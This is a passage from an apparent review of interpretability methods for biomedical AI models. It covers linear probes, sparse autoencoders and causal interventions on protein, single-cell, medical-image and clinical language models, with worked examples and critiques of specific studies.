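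Low selectivity does not prove that the information is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to mean that the reason for the probe's success is unclear. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. The random-label control is valid only if the activations contain nothing that could help with random labels. This is doubtful, because a model that represents exactly which word or gene it received makes any fixed labelling easy to learn.

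### Protein models

*High-resolution dissection of concept acquisition in different families of protein language models* (Whitfield, Marty and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed map of what protein models hold in each layer. It covers 8 models from the ESM2 and AMPLIFY families and 22 concepts taken from annotations of human proteins. Early layers best captured basic chemical properties and short sequence motifs. Local structure, such as helices, came next, and the middle layers best captured domains, the larger units from which many proteins are built. How well the concepts could be recovered linearly depended more on the amount of training data and computation than on the number of weights.

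Joeres and colleagues' scores fit this last finding. The table gives the Matthews correlation between a linear probe's predictions and the true labels at each model's best layer. The correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Model | Local structure (3 types) | Amino acid binds a small molecule | Membrane protein | Soluble protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million weights | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.641 | 0.360 |
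| ESM-2, 650 million weights | 0.780 | 0.332 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| ESMC, 300 million weights | 0.780 | 0.331 | 0.700 | 0.423 |
| ProstT5 | 0.821 | 0.417 | 0.705 | 0.421 |

ESMC performs about as well as an ESM-2 model more than twice its size, though the two differ in design as well as training. ProstT5, which was also trained on protein structures, scores best on local structure and binding. Even so, its score of 0.417 is modest for binding sites, which matter most to a drug researcher. The model may represent these sites poorly or in a form that a linear probe cannot separate. The labels may also omit undiscovered sites, which would count as errors when the probe finds them.

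### Single-cell and clinical language models

The cell-type classifiers that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explained with attribution were linear probes. These probes made at most five errors for each model when classifying broad types of blood and brain cells. The 22 blood subtypes were harder to classify at every depth the team tested. In early and intermediate layers, averaging the activations of all tokens generally gave better results than using a single token, but towards the final layers the information became concentrated in one summary token.

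Near-perfect probe accuracy on broad cell types may reflect information that was already easy to extract from the raw measurements. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) applied linear methods directly to carefully normalised measurements of gene activity. These methods matched or came close to the best published results on several benchmarks, and outperformed foundation models on cell types and organisms absent from the training data. If a linear classifier can identify a cell type from the raw measurements, a probe that does so from scGPT's activations shows only that scGPT has kept the information. The probe suggests that the model has added something only if it beats the same classifier trained on the raw input.

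Probes can also test whether a clinical language model has memorised private details about the patients in its training data. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on hospital notes and tested whether they could recover which patient had which condition. Simple probes did not recover meaningful private information. The team cautioned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed, so the result does not prove that a hospital can safely publish such a model.

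### How probes mislead

A probe's score can be too high when related examples appear in both the training and test sets. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues*, tested whether similarity between two genes' activations helps to predict that one regulates the other. In kidney cells, adding scGPT's similarities raised a classifier's AUROC from 0.505 to 0.627. A simpler version of the measure had passed a test with shuffled labels, in which only 1 of 40 shuffles did as well. The gain remained when none of the regulators in the test set had appeared in training, and also when none of the targets had. But when both genes in every test pair were new, the gain fell to at most 0.003 in any tissue. The gain apparently depended on at least one gene in each pair appearing in the training data, which the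 shuffled-label test had not detected. The stricter split also leaves fewer pairs for training, which may account for part of the fall.

Correlated labels can make a probe's results misleading even when the split is sound. Two of the tasks in Joeres and colleagues' study were to predict a protein's melting temperature, at which it loses its shape, and to predict the species it came from. These properties are closely related, since microbes that live in hot springs need proteins that withstand heat. The best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.835 with the true melting temperatures, but a probe could do well on this task by recognising the species. An investigator could test whether the probe still ranks proteins correctly by melting temperature within one species.

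*Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* applies a similar check to six protein families and four models, using the similarity of embeddings instead of a probe. Shuffling a protein's amino acids destroys its motifs but keeps its composition. The shuffled proteins often separated into families at least as well as the real ones. A probe that recognises a family may therefore depend on the family's amino acid composition rather than on any motif.

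A probe can also learn the task itself from whatever the network passes on. Random weights scramble an input but keep most of its information, so a probe may succeed even on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a probe that detected the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares six models of brain-wave recordings with untrained copies. For identifying stages of sleep, the untrained copy equalled or beat the trained model in three of the six cases, although training improved one model's score by 0.135. For detecting the brain's response to a stimulus, training improved the scores of five of the six models by 0.032 to 0.065. The scores of two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so an investigator needs several copies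 to judge gains of that size.

A model may hold information that would improve its output but not use it. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), the classifier at the end of a fine-tuned scGPT reached an F1 score of 0.329 at best on one subtype of oligodendrocyte, a brain cell that insulates nerve fibres. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. A separate probe on the same embeddings reached 0.465. For Geneformer, the corresponding scores were 0 and 0.175. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on part of the test set, while the model's own classifier had to generalise from the training set.

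### Race in chest X-rays

The best-known medical dispute over whether models use the information they represent concerns race. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays from sources outside the training data, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists know of no visible sign of race in such images. Body mass index alone predicted race poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55, and the networks still did well on images filtered until a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays. These results established that the images carry information about race. But the team had trained the networks to predict race, so the results left open whether a network trained to detect disease would represent or use that information.

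In 2023, Ben Glocker and colleagues froze the layers of disease-detection networks and trained a new last layer to predict race, a form of probing. They concluded that this test alone could not establish whether a model used race in its diagnoses, so they added other analyses. In one, they resampled the test patients to correct for differences between racial groups in their make-up and in how common disease was. The models' rates of false alarms and missed cases differed between groups, and part of the difference disappeared after this correction.

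Algebra shows why the probe was not enough. Suppose a model's last layer computes a disease score s = u·a + c from its activations a, and let d be the difference between the average activations of two groups. Their average scores then differ by u·d. In the blood model u is (0, 3), so if two groups differ only in methylation, with d = (0.4, 0), then u·d = 0. A probe could tell the groups apart even though their average scores are the same. If u·d is not zero, the model may still not be using race, because one group may be older or have more disease. Glocker's team therefore resampled the patients.

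Later work found stronger signs that models use the information they encode. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that disease classifiers relied on demographic information as a shortcut. Correcting for the shortcut narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals. At new hospitals, models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer.

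William Lotter showed in the same year that the technical settings used to take and process an X-ray influence a network's predictions of race. When he adjusted for those settings, without using patients' race, disease models became less likely to miss illness in underserved groups. A hospital that can decode race from its disease model should therefore examine its imaging procedures before concluding that the model is responding to patients' bodies.

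## Sparse autoencoders: finding concepts nobody specified

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can detect only properties that somebody has already named. To find concepts that nobody specified, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels. The SAE learns a large set of features and splits each activation into a few of them. Researchers then work out what the features mean. Like a probe, an SAE provides evidence about what a model represents, but not about whether the model uses it.

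### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest place to look for concepts is the individual numbers of an activation, which researchers call neurons. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared every neuron in the smallest version of the protein model ESM-2, which has 320 neurons per layer, with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. At most 46 neurons in any layer clearly matched a concept, and the matches covered only 15 concepts.

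The usual explanation is superposition. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and let the patterns overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three properties of an amino acid: that it binds zinc, starts a helix, or forms a disulphide bond (a link between two sulphur atoms). It could use these directions:

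- binds zinc: (1, 0)
- starts a helix: (−0.5, 0.87)
- forms a disulphide bond: (−0.5, −0.87)

At strength 2, an amino acid that starts a helix has the activation (−1, 1.73), and one that forms a disulphide bond has (−1, −1.73). The first neuron's value is −1 for both and 2 for a zinc binder. Neither neuron represents a single property, but the two values together identify each one.

### How the method works

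An investigator runs the model on many inputs and saves the activations of one layer. Simon and Zou used 5 million proteins. The SAE then encodes each activation x as a list of feature strengths f, and decodes the list into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder subtracts a learned baseline b_d from its input and multiplies the result by the weights W_e, which gives one number per feature. It then adds the constants b_e, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero, which gives each feature's strength. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results and adds b_d back.

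Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Without the penalty, a large SAE could reach zero error by copying the positive and negative parts of each neuron into separate features, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Onkar Singh Gujral, whose study of ESM was discussed earlier, told MIT News that making the representation very sparse makes it interpretable, even though nobody trains an SAE for that purpose.

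In the two-neuron example, a good SAE would have the three directions as the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d, with b_d and b_e at zero. For the amino acid that starts a helix, multiplying by W_e gives −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, so only the helix feature is active, and decoding returns (−1, 1.73). If an amino acid both binds zinc and starts a helix, its activation is (1, 1.73) and the SAE gives strengths of 1, 1 and 0. These are the right two features but at half their true strength, which shows why superposition is easiest to undo when few concepts occur together.

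Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature strengths, setting the rest to zero. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) chose this TopK design because it reconstructs activations better at a given sparsity and lets the investigator set the number of active features directly. They note that it may increase feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. For example, a "helix" feature might be inactive on buried helices because a "buried helix" feature already accounts for them.

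The number and kind of features an SAE finds depend partly on settings the investigator chooses, and there is no single correct setting. When Adams and colleagues allowed fewer active features or made the SAE larger, more of its features responded to single protein families. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as training several SAEs and comparing them, for instance by how well the model still predicts when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and by how many features are "dead" (never active).

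### Giving features names

The features of a trained SAE have numbers but no labels. To interpret a feature, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most strongly, then compare the feature with a database or ask a language model to describe it.

Simon and Zou compared the amino acids on which each feature was active with the annotations in Swiss-Prot. Ordinary recall was a poor measure for domains, which can be hundreds of amino acids long. One feature was active on just two positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was active nowhere else, so its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active on any amino acid in it, which raises this feature's recall and F1 to 1. The rule is reasonable, but the label "tyrosine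 recombinase domain" then describes where the feature occurs, and the feature may respond only to those two positions.

They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The second set guards against chance matches, but the threshold is lenient. A feature that found every domain with a precision of 0.34 would pass, even though about two-thirds of the amino acids it marked would lie outside the concept.

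*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) labelled a feature in single-cell models if the 20 genes that activated it most strongly overlapped with a known pathway or other gene set more than chance would predict. This rule is looser because a feature can pass when only some of its genes belong to a set, and it can match several sets at once. The labelled Geneformer features matched nearly eight sets each on average.

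Language models can describe features that no database covers. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature. They tested the description by having Claude use it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. Claude predicted only the feature's maximum activation in each protein and could read database information about the protein, so a description could score well without identifying which amino acids activated the feature.

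Experts may also disagree about what to name a feature. Metzger and colleagues imagine one that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might call it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", and the two diagnoses can lead to different treatment. Metzger and colleagues recommend that developers keep every rater's label and report how often the raters agreed.

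### Proteins and DNA

Protein models have received the most attention, partly because databases describe so many proteins in detail. *InterPLM* later appeared in Nature Methods. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied InterPLM's matching rule to a much larger version of ESM-2. Gujral and colleagues published their study in PNAS in 2025, and MIT described it in *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. The newest of these SAEs is for ESMC, a protein model described in Biohub's *ESMC 6B* and in a 2026 paper by Salvatore Candido and colleagues.

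| Study | Model | Features in one SAE | How features got labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million weights | 10,240 | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept | Up to 2,548 features per layer matched, covering up to 143 concepts |
| *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* | ESM-2, 3 billion weights | 20,480 | The same rule | 233 of 476 concepts matched |
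| Adams and colleagues | ESM-2, 650 million weights | 4,096 when comparing layers | F1 above 0.7 for membership of one protein family | Family features most common in early to middle layers |
| MIT | ESM | About 20,000 | Claude compared features with known protein properties | Mostly protein families and certain functions, such as metabolic processes |
| Biohub | ESMC, 6 billion weights | 16,384 | GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions | Every feature described |

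Simon and Zou found that 2,548 SAE features matched a concept, compared with 46 neurons, but the SAE had 32 times as many features as the layer had neurons. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons. The features matched 143 different concepts and the neurons matched 15. This is better evidence that the SAE separated concepts that the neurons mix, although a larger set of candidates also has more chances to match each concept.

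SAEs find more concepts in a larger protein model. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* also tested the smallest ESM-2 and found only 72 to 95 of the 476 concepts, depending on the SAE's design. The SAE's size and sparsity were the same for both models, so the difference came from the protein model and not from the number of features. It was largest for domains, where coverage was at most 28% with the smallest model and 76% with the larger one.

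Many features were more specific than biologists might expect. Adams and colleagues found several features for helices rather than a single one. One was for the beginning of a helix and one was for buried helices. Another feature responded strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that protect bacteria from penicillin, and only weakly to similar helices in other proteins. Such features suggest that ESM-2 represents proteins partly by family. A drug researcher might therefore trust the model less on a protein with no known relatives.

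*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) counts ESMC features by category, including 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,984 for sites that bind small molecules and 1,189 for catalysis. A language model can write a description of almost any set of proteins, so the fact that all 16,384 features have one is not evidence that the descriptions are right. Anyone who relies on a description should check whether it predicts how the feature responds to new proteins.

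Researchers have also applied SAEs to models trained on DNA. *PairSAE* (2026) lists one of these, Evo 2, among the models that have yielded interpretable features. Evo 2's developers, Garyk Brixi and colleagues, reported features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, for sites where transcription factors bind, and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes, none of which were labelled for the model during training.

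### Single cells

Kendiukhov trained an SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, keeping 32 active features for each gene in each cell. This produced an atlas of 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. The SAEs reproduced about 82% of the variance in Geneformer's activations and 90% in scGPT's, so the atlas leaves out part of what the layers compute.

About 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features matched at least one known gene set. In Geneformer's first layer, one feature responded most strongly to genes that drive cell division and another to genes that copy and repair DNA. Later layers had more features for broad processes, such as cell differentiation. Features that tended to be active together formed 141 groups in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT, many with a recognisable theme such as immune signalling or metabolism.

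Kendiukhov set the size of each SAE at four times the number of neurons in the layer, which gave Geneformer 4,608 features per layer, and then added up the features from all 18 layers. The totals therefore do not count distinct concepts. Only 2% to 3% of the features in one layer had a close match in the next, so the same pathway may appear many times in slightly different forms.

He also reports that 99.8% of the Geneformer features are invisible to singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the main axes along which activations vary. This figure was bound to be high because he compared the features with only 50 axes in each layer. The features point in nearly perpendicular directions, so only about two could have been close enough to any one axis to count as aligned. At most about 100 of a layer's 4,608 features, or about 2%, could have met that standard.

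Kendiukhov's most important finding is that there was little evidence that the features represent regulation (which genes a transcription factor controls) rather than only which genes tend to be active together. He tested this using cells from a leukaemia line in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time. At least one feature changed for 92 of 100 genes, but only 3 of 48 transcription factors changed features that matched their known target genes.

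The SAE itself might have been the problem because it was trained on only one type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained another on leukaemia, immune, kidney and lung cells. With the new SAE, 5 of the 48 transcription factors passed, but none of the original three was among them, which suggests that the results were largely due to chance. He concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer.

That agrees with his earlier finding that attention in these models mostly reflects genes that are active together. However, both SAE tests relied on the same incomplete list of known targets, and in the first test an average of only 2.5 features responded to each altered gene. The first test could therefore have missed some regulatory information. He also ran it only on Geneformer, so it does not establish the same limit for scGPT.

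### Medical images and clinical text

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. The SAE turned the 512 numbers of MedCLIP's last layer into 8,192 features, 30% of which were dead.

They first measured how far each feature concentrated on one medical finding. They calculated its correlation with each of 14 labels, converted the correlations into shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and computed the entropy

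H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if a feature correlates with only one label and about 3.8 if it correlates equally with all 14. The SAE's features averaged 2.25, a small improvement on the 2.38 averaged by MedCLIP's own neurons. This is equivalent to correlating equally with about 4.8 labels instead of 5.2. Even a perfect feature would score above 0, because findings such as fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart often occur in the same patient.

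The researchers then had MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, name each feature from the X-rays that activated it most. MedGemma then used the name to pick out activating images from a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. It exceeded 70% for 21 differently named SAE features but for only two of MedCLIP's neurons. This gap is partly due to the SAE having many more features, but a larger share of its features also scored high. The best feature, named as severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, reached 82%. No radiologist checked the names, and Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to do so.

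Renzulli and colleagues also cite studies that used SAEs to find biases in the data behind a melanoma detector, identify cell types in tissue slides and write radiology reports. The report-writing system converts parts of the image into SAE features, which help produce the text. A radiologist could therefore trace a sentence back to those features, but a wrongly named feature would still mislead her.

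Metzger and colleagues propose using SAEs on clinical language models but report no experiments of their own. If a model diagnosed acute heart failure and its active features included "interstitial edema" and "congestive heart failure", a physician would learn which concepts the model had represented at that layer, but not whether the diagnosis was right. They therefore recommend SAEs for auditing models but not for validating them clinically. SAEs are also costly because each layer needs its own. They estimate that training one on a large language model takes 500 to 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and typically costs $1,000 to $4,000.

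Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, combined SAEs with attribution. They used ModernBERT, a language model fine-tuned on data from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. Attribution methods often disagree, and the team suspected that neurons with mixed meanings were one reason. They therefore calculated how much each SAE feature contributed to the prediction and passed these scores back to the input:

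Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ × ∂fᵢ/∂uₖ

Here uₖ is an input value, ∂fᵢ/∂uₖ is how strongly it affects feature i, ψᵢ is that feature's contribution to the prediction, and Φₖ is the input value's score. The team calculated these scores with six attribution methods and trained another network, which they call an optimiser, to combine them into one explanation.

The team measured stability as how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values mean more stable explanations. For patients with Alzheimer's, gradient × activation, which is the same calculation as gradient × input but applied to a layer, scored 5.61 without the SAE and 5.63 with it. The optimiser, a network that the team had trained partly for stability, scored 5.05 without the SAE and 1.62 with it. The SAE therefore made explanations much more stable when combined with the optimiser, but not when combined with gradient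 × activation.

A stable explanation can also be unfaithful, since an explanation that was the same for every patient would be perfectly stable. ModernBERT correctly distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in 72% of ADNI cases. When the model was applied without retraining to a second dataset, BrainLAT, its accuracy was only 55%, yet the combined method's stability score for Alzheimer's patients improved to 0.68. A doctor could easily mistake such stable explanations for a sign that the predictions were reliable.

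### When the concept is known in advance

If an investigator already knows what to look for, a probe is usually the better choice. A hospital that suspects the blood model represents courier delays can label 2,000 samples and train a probe within minutes. To use an SAE, the hospital would need many more activations for training, and then the same labels to find out which feature, if any, responds to delays. The SAE might also split the concept among several features, as happened with helices in ESM-2, whereas a probe combines the relevant directions automatically.

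In the most direct comparison on a protein model, Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on ESM-2's activations and on SAE features computed from them. The probes predicted a protein's local structure, its location in the cell, its melting temperature, and whether hamster cells can produce it. The two kinds of probe performed about equally well, though those trained on SAE features did better in most layers for local structure. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the many SAE features that respond to local structure. SAE features cannot add information to the activations, but they can put existing information in a form that is easier for a linear probe to use.

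The main advantage of the SAE probe was that people could interpret it. A coefficient for a feature that responds to a known motif suggests to a biologist why the probe made its prediction, while one for an ordinary neuron means little. Adams and colleagues found features that corresponded to known causes of heat resistance and of a protein's location. Other features predicted these properties but had no known function, and the team treated them as hypotheses.

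Results from general language models are less favourable. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with standard methods on more than 100 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for the SAE probes. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE probes did, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. The team then deprioritised SAE research. Neither group tested a biomedical model, but their results put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes an SAE to detect a known concept.

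Some researchers use labels to train the SAE itself. *ProtSAE* (2025) describes an SAE trained with protein annotations so that chosen features correspond to chosen concepts. This may produce cleaner features for known concepts, but they cannot count as independent discoveries, because the researchers supplied the concepts.

### Features without a label

In some studies, most features match nothing in a database. Fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and 41% to 55% of the features in each Geneformer layer had no label. Biologists hope some of the unlabelled features are discoveries, but there are several more ordinary explanations.

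The database may be incomplete. One of Simon and Zou's features marked a Nudix box, a short motif found in a group of enzymes, and all but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had that label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the exception, so the feature had found a label missing from Swiss-Prot but not a new fact. Outside reviewers of *InterPLM* asked whether a standard search for similar sequences would also have found the missing label. Until someone makes that comparison, the example does not show that SAEs improve on existing tools. Gaps in databases are common, however. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 of them in 2025.

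A feature may also respond to something biologists know but the chosen database does not record. One of Simon and Zou's features marked a known type of helix that had no label in Swiss-Prot. The helix is built from repeats of six amino acids and occurs in proteins with very different functions.

Other unlabelled features may be mixtures. An SAE that is too small, or that allows the wrong number of active features, can merge two concepts or divide one at an arbitrary point. Kendiukhov looked for evidence that the unlabelled Geneformer features are meaningful and found that 95% to 98.5% of them belonged to groups that also contained labelled features. But, as he acknowledges, each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which together covered at least 96% of all features, so almost any feature would have shared a group with labelled ones. Only 2% to 3% of the unlabelled features formed clusters of their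 own with similar genes.

Technical artefacts are a particular risk in medicine. MedGemma labelled one MedCLIP feature as a severe collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place". Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so the feature may respond partly to the treatment. A detector that relied on it could miss untreated patients. If the label had omitted the tubes, the feature would have looked like a sound medical concept. Features can also reflect the input data more than anything the model has learned. Simon and Zou found hundreds of features for single amino acids even after scrambling the weights of ESM-2.

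Finally, a feature may represent new biology. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes an SAE trained on a model that predicts how well nanobodies, small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Features associated with high melting temperatures marked disulphide bonds, other positions known to be stabilising, and amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The new findings are more credible because the features also marked known positions. But an amino acid can accompany stability without causing it, for example because a stable family of nanobodies inherited it. To test for causation, a laboratory would have to change the amino acids and measure the melting temperature.

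Comparing models can help a biologist choose which features to test. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* reports that 78% of learned features in ESM-2 and ESM-3 had a counterpart in the other model, compared with 14% when the data were shuffled. The shared features accounted for nearly all the functional knowledge found in the two models. An unlabelled feature that appears in both models is therefore a better candidate for an experiment than a feature found in only one.

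## Intervention: finding which internal parts cause the output

An SAE may find a DNA repair feature in a cell model, but the model might produce the same output without it. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers change it while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

### Four ways to intervene

| Method | Input | Operation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One example | Set an internal part to zero or to its average value | Change in the output |
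| Activation patching | Two examples that produce different outputs | Copy one activation from the first run into the second | Share of the difference that the copy restores |
| Steering | One example and a direction, such as that of a learned feature | Add a multiple of the direction to an activation | Shift of the output towards a chosen property |
| Circuit tracing | One or many examples | Change one part and follow the effect into later layers | Strength of each link between parts |

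Ablation requires choosing which value counts as "off". In the blood model, setting the share of unusual fragments q to zero lowers the patient's score from 0.8 to −1. Setting it to the average of all patients, say 0.1, lowers the score only to −0.7. The average is often the better choice because it is closer to the values that normally occur in the model.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from another real example. The investigator runs the model on a clean input, which produces the behaviour she wants to explain, and on a corrupted input, which does not. She then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and computes

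recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean output is 4, the corrupted output 1 and the patched output 2.5, the recovery is (2.5 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.5, so the copied activation restores half of the difference. For the blood model, suppose the clean patient has methylation level m = 0.7 and q = 0.6, which gives a score of 0.8, and the corrupted patient has m = 0.3 and q = 0.1, which gives −0.7. Copying q from the clean patient gives a recovery of 1, while copying m gives 0, even though a probe could tell the two patients apart by m.

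She can also copy from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether a part is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model outputs 3 if either of two parts is active and 0 if neither is. Both parts are active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted one. Copying either part into the corrupted run restores the whole output, so each has a recovery of 1. Copying either part into the clean run changes nothing, because the other part is still active. Recovery scores therefore need not add up to 1, and papers should state the direction of patching.

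For steering with an SAE feature, a common formula is

h′ = h + (α − 1)·a·d

where h is the activation, a the feature's strength, d its direction and α the factor by which the investigator multiplies the strength. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, an amino acid that starts a helix had the activation (−1, 1.73). Doubling its helix feature (α = 2) gives (−2, 3.46), and the later layers then process this new activation.

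In circuit tracing, investigators repeat such changes for many parts and map the links between them. Testing each link normally requires another run of the model, so they often test only some parts or estimate the effects from gradients.

### A circuit for protein contacts

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues traced how the protein model ESM-2 predicts which amino acids touch in a folded protein. They hid most of the sequence of two proteins and looked for a point where revealing a few more amino acids greatly raised the score for predicted contacts. For the bacterial enzyme MetXA, revealing two more raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58. For TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86. They used the version with the extra amino acids revealed as the clean input and the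 version without them as the corrupted input.

The team used the SAEs that Adams and colleagues had trained on ESM-2. They ranked every pair of feature and protein position by how much putting its corrupted value into the clean run lowered the score. Then they looked for the smallest set of pairs whose clean values preserved 70% of the clean score when all other pairs had their corrupted values. This took 2,401 pairs for MetXA (0.022% of the total) and 1,801 for TOP2 (0.015%).

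These percentages make the circuits look simpler than they are. Most SAE features are inactive at any given position, so most of the pairs could not have affected the output. The SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of each activation, and in some layers the output depended heavily on this unexplained remainder. When the team corrupted every feature in one layer of TOP2, the contact score was still 0.59, almost exactly the 70% threshold.

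When Nainani and colleagues inspected the features, they found a sequence of two steps. Features in an early layer responded to short motifs, such as an isoleucine two positions further along. Features in later layers responded to whole domains. To test whether the domain features depended on the motif features, they used path patching:

1. Give a motif feature its corrupted value and record the value that a later domain feature takes as a result.
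2. Start a new clean run, give only the domain feature the recorded value, and measure the change in the contact score.

The second run isolates the effect that passes through this link. Several motif features did affect the contact score through the feature for MetXA's own domain. But only 28 of the 316 strongest links in MetXA connected two features that the team could label, so the two-step account covers a small part of the circuit. In one layer, features for domains MetXA lacks mattered about four times as much as those for the domain it has. The team suggests that ESM-2 compares related folds, but the labels of those features may also be too narrow.

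*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) describes a circuit in ESMFold, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. The paper uses integrated gradients to link the circuit's features and reports that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. That agreement makes the circuit plausible, but ablating the links would test more directly whether the circuit is faithful to how ESMFold computes its predictions.

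### Circuits in single-cell models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, traced links between SAE features in Geneformer and scGPT. He chose the 30 features with the most biological annotations in each of several layers and set them to zero one at a time. He then ran the remaining layers and measured the change in every later feature across 200 cells. The strength of a link was

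d = average change / standard deviation

He counted a link if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of the cells. Across four combinations of model, SAE and cells, he reports 96,892 links. The exact number is uncertain because he gives the total for one Geneformer experiment as 52,116, but his counts by layer for that experiment add up to about 165,000.

Some links resemble textbook biology. Removing a DNA repair feature from Geneformer's first layer weakened a feature for the response to DNA damage in the next layer (d = −1.87). It caused a larger drop in a later feature for the kinetochore, which helps separate chromosomes when a cell divides (d = −3.47). Kendiukhov calls such links "inhibitory" because removing the first feature weakens the second. A biologist would call them "activating", since the first feature normally strengthens the second.

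Among links where both features had biological annotations, about 53% in each model joined features with at least one annotation in common. This figure needs a comparison with randomly paired features. Kendiukhov considers it far above chance because there are thousands of possible annotations, but he had picked the features with the most annotations, and two unrelated features with long lists could easily share a broad term. The DNA repair feature, for example, shares 113 annotations with its first target. The figure also depends on the SAE, since it rose to 69% in Geneformer when he used SAEs trained on more tissues, although Geneformer itself had not changed.

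The agreement between the two models is better evidence. Kendiukhov grouped the links by the biological processes they connect and found 1,142 pairs of processes in both Geneformer and scGPT, compared with about 107 when he shuffled the labels. The models differ in design, so the shared links probably reflect something in the training data, but this could just be that certain genes tend to be active together.

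In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated all 4,065 features that were active often enough in one Geneformer layer, instead of selecting features by annotation, and measured the effects in three later layers. This produced 1,393,850 links. Of the 20 features with the most links, 8 had no biological annotation, about the same proportion as among all the features. A map that starts from well-annotated features will therefore miss many of the most influential ones. However, he used only 20 cells per feature, so some of the links may not recur in other cells.

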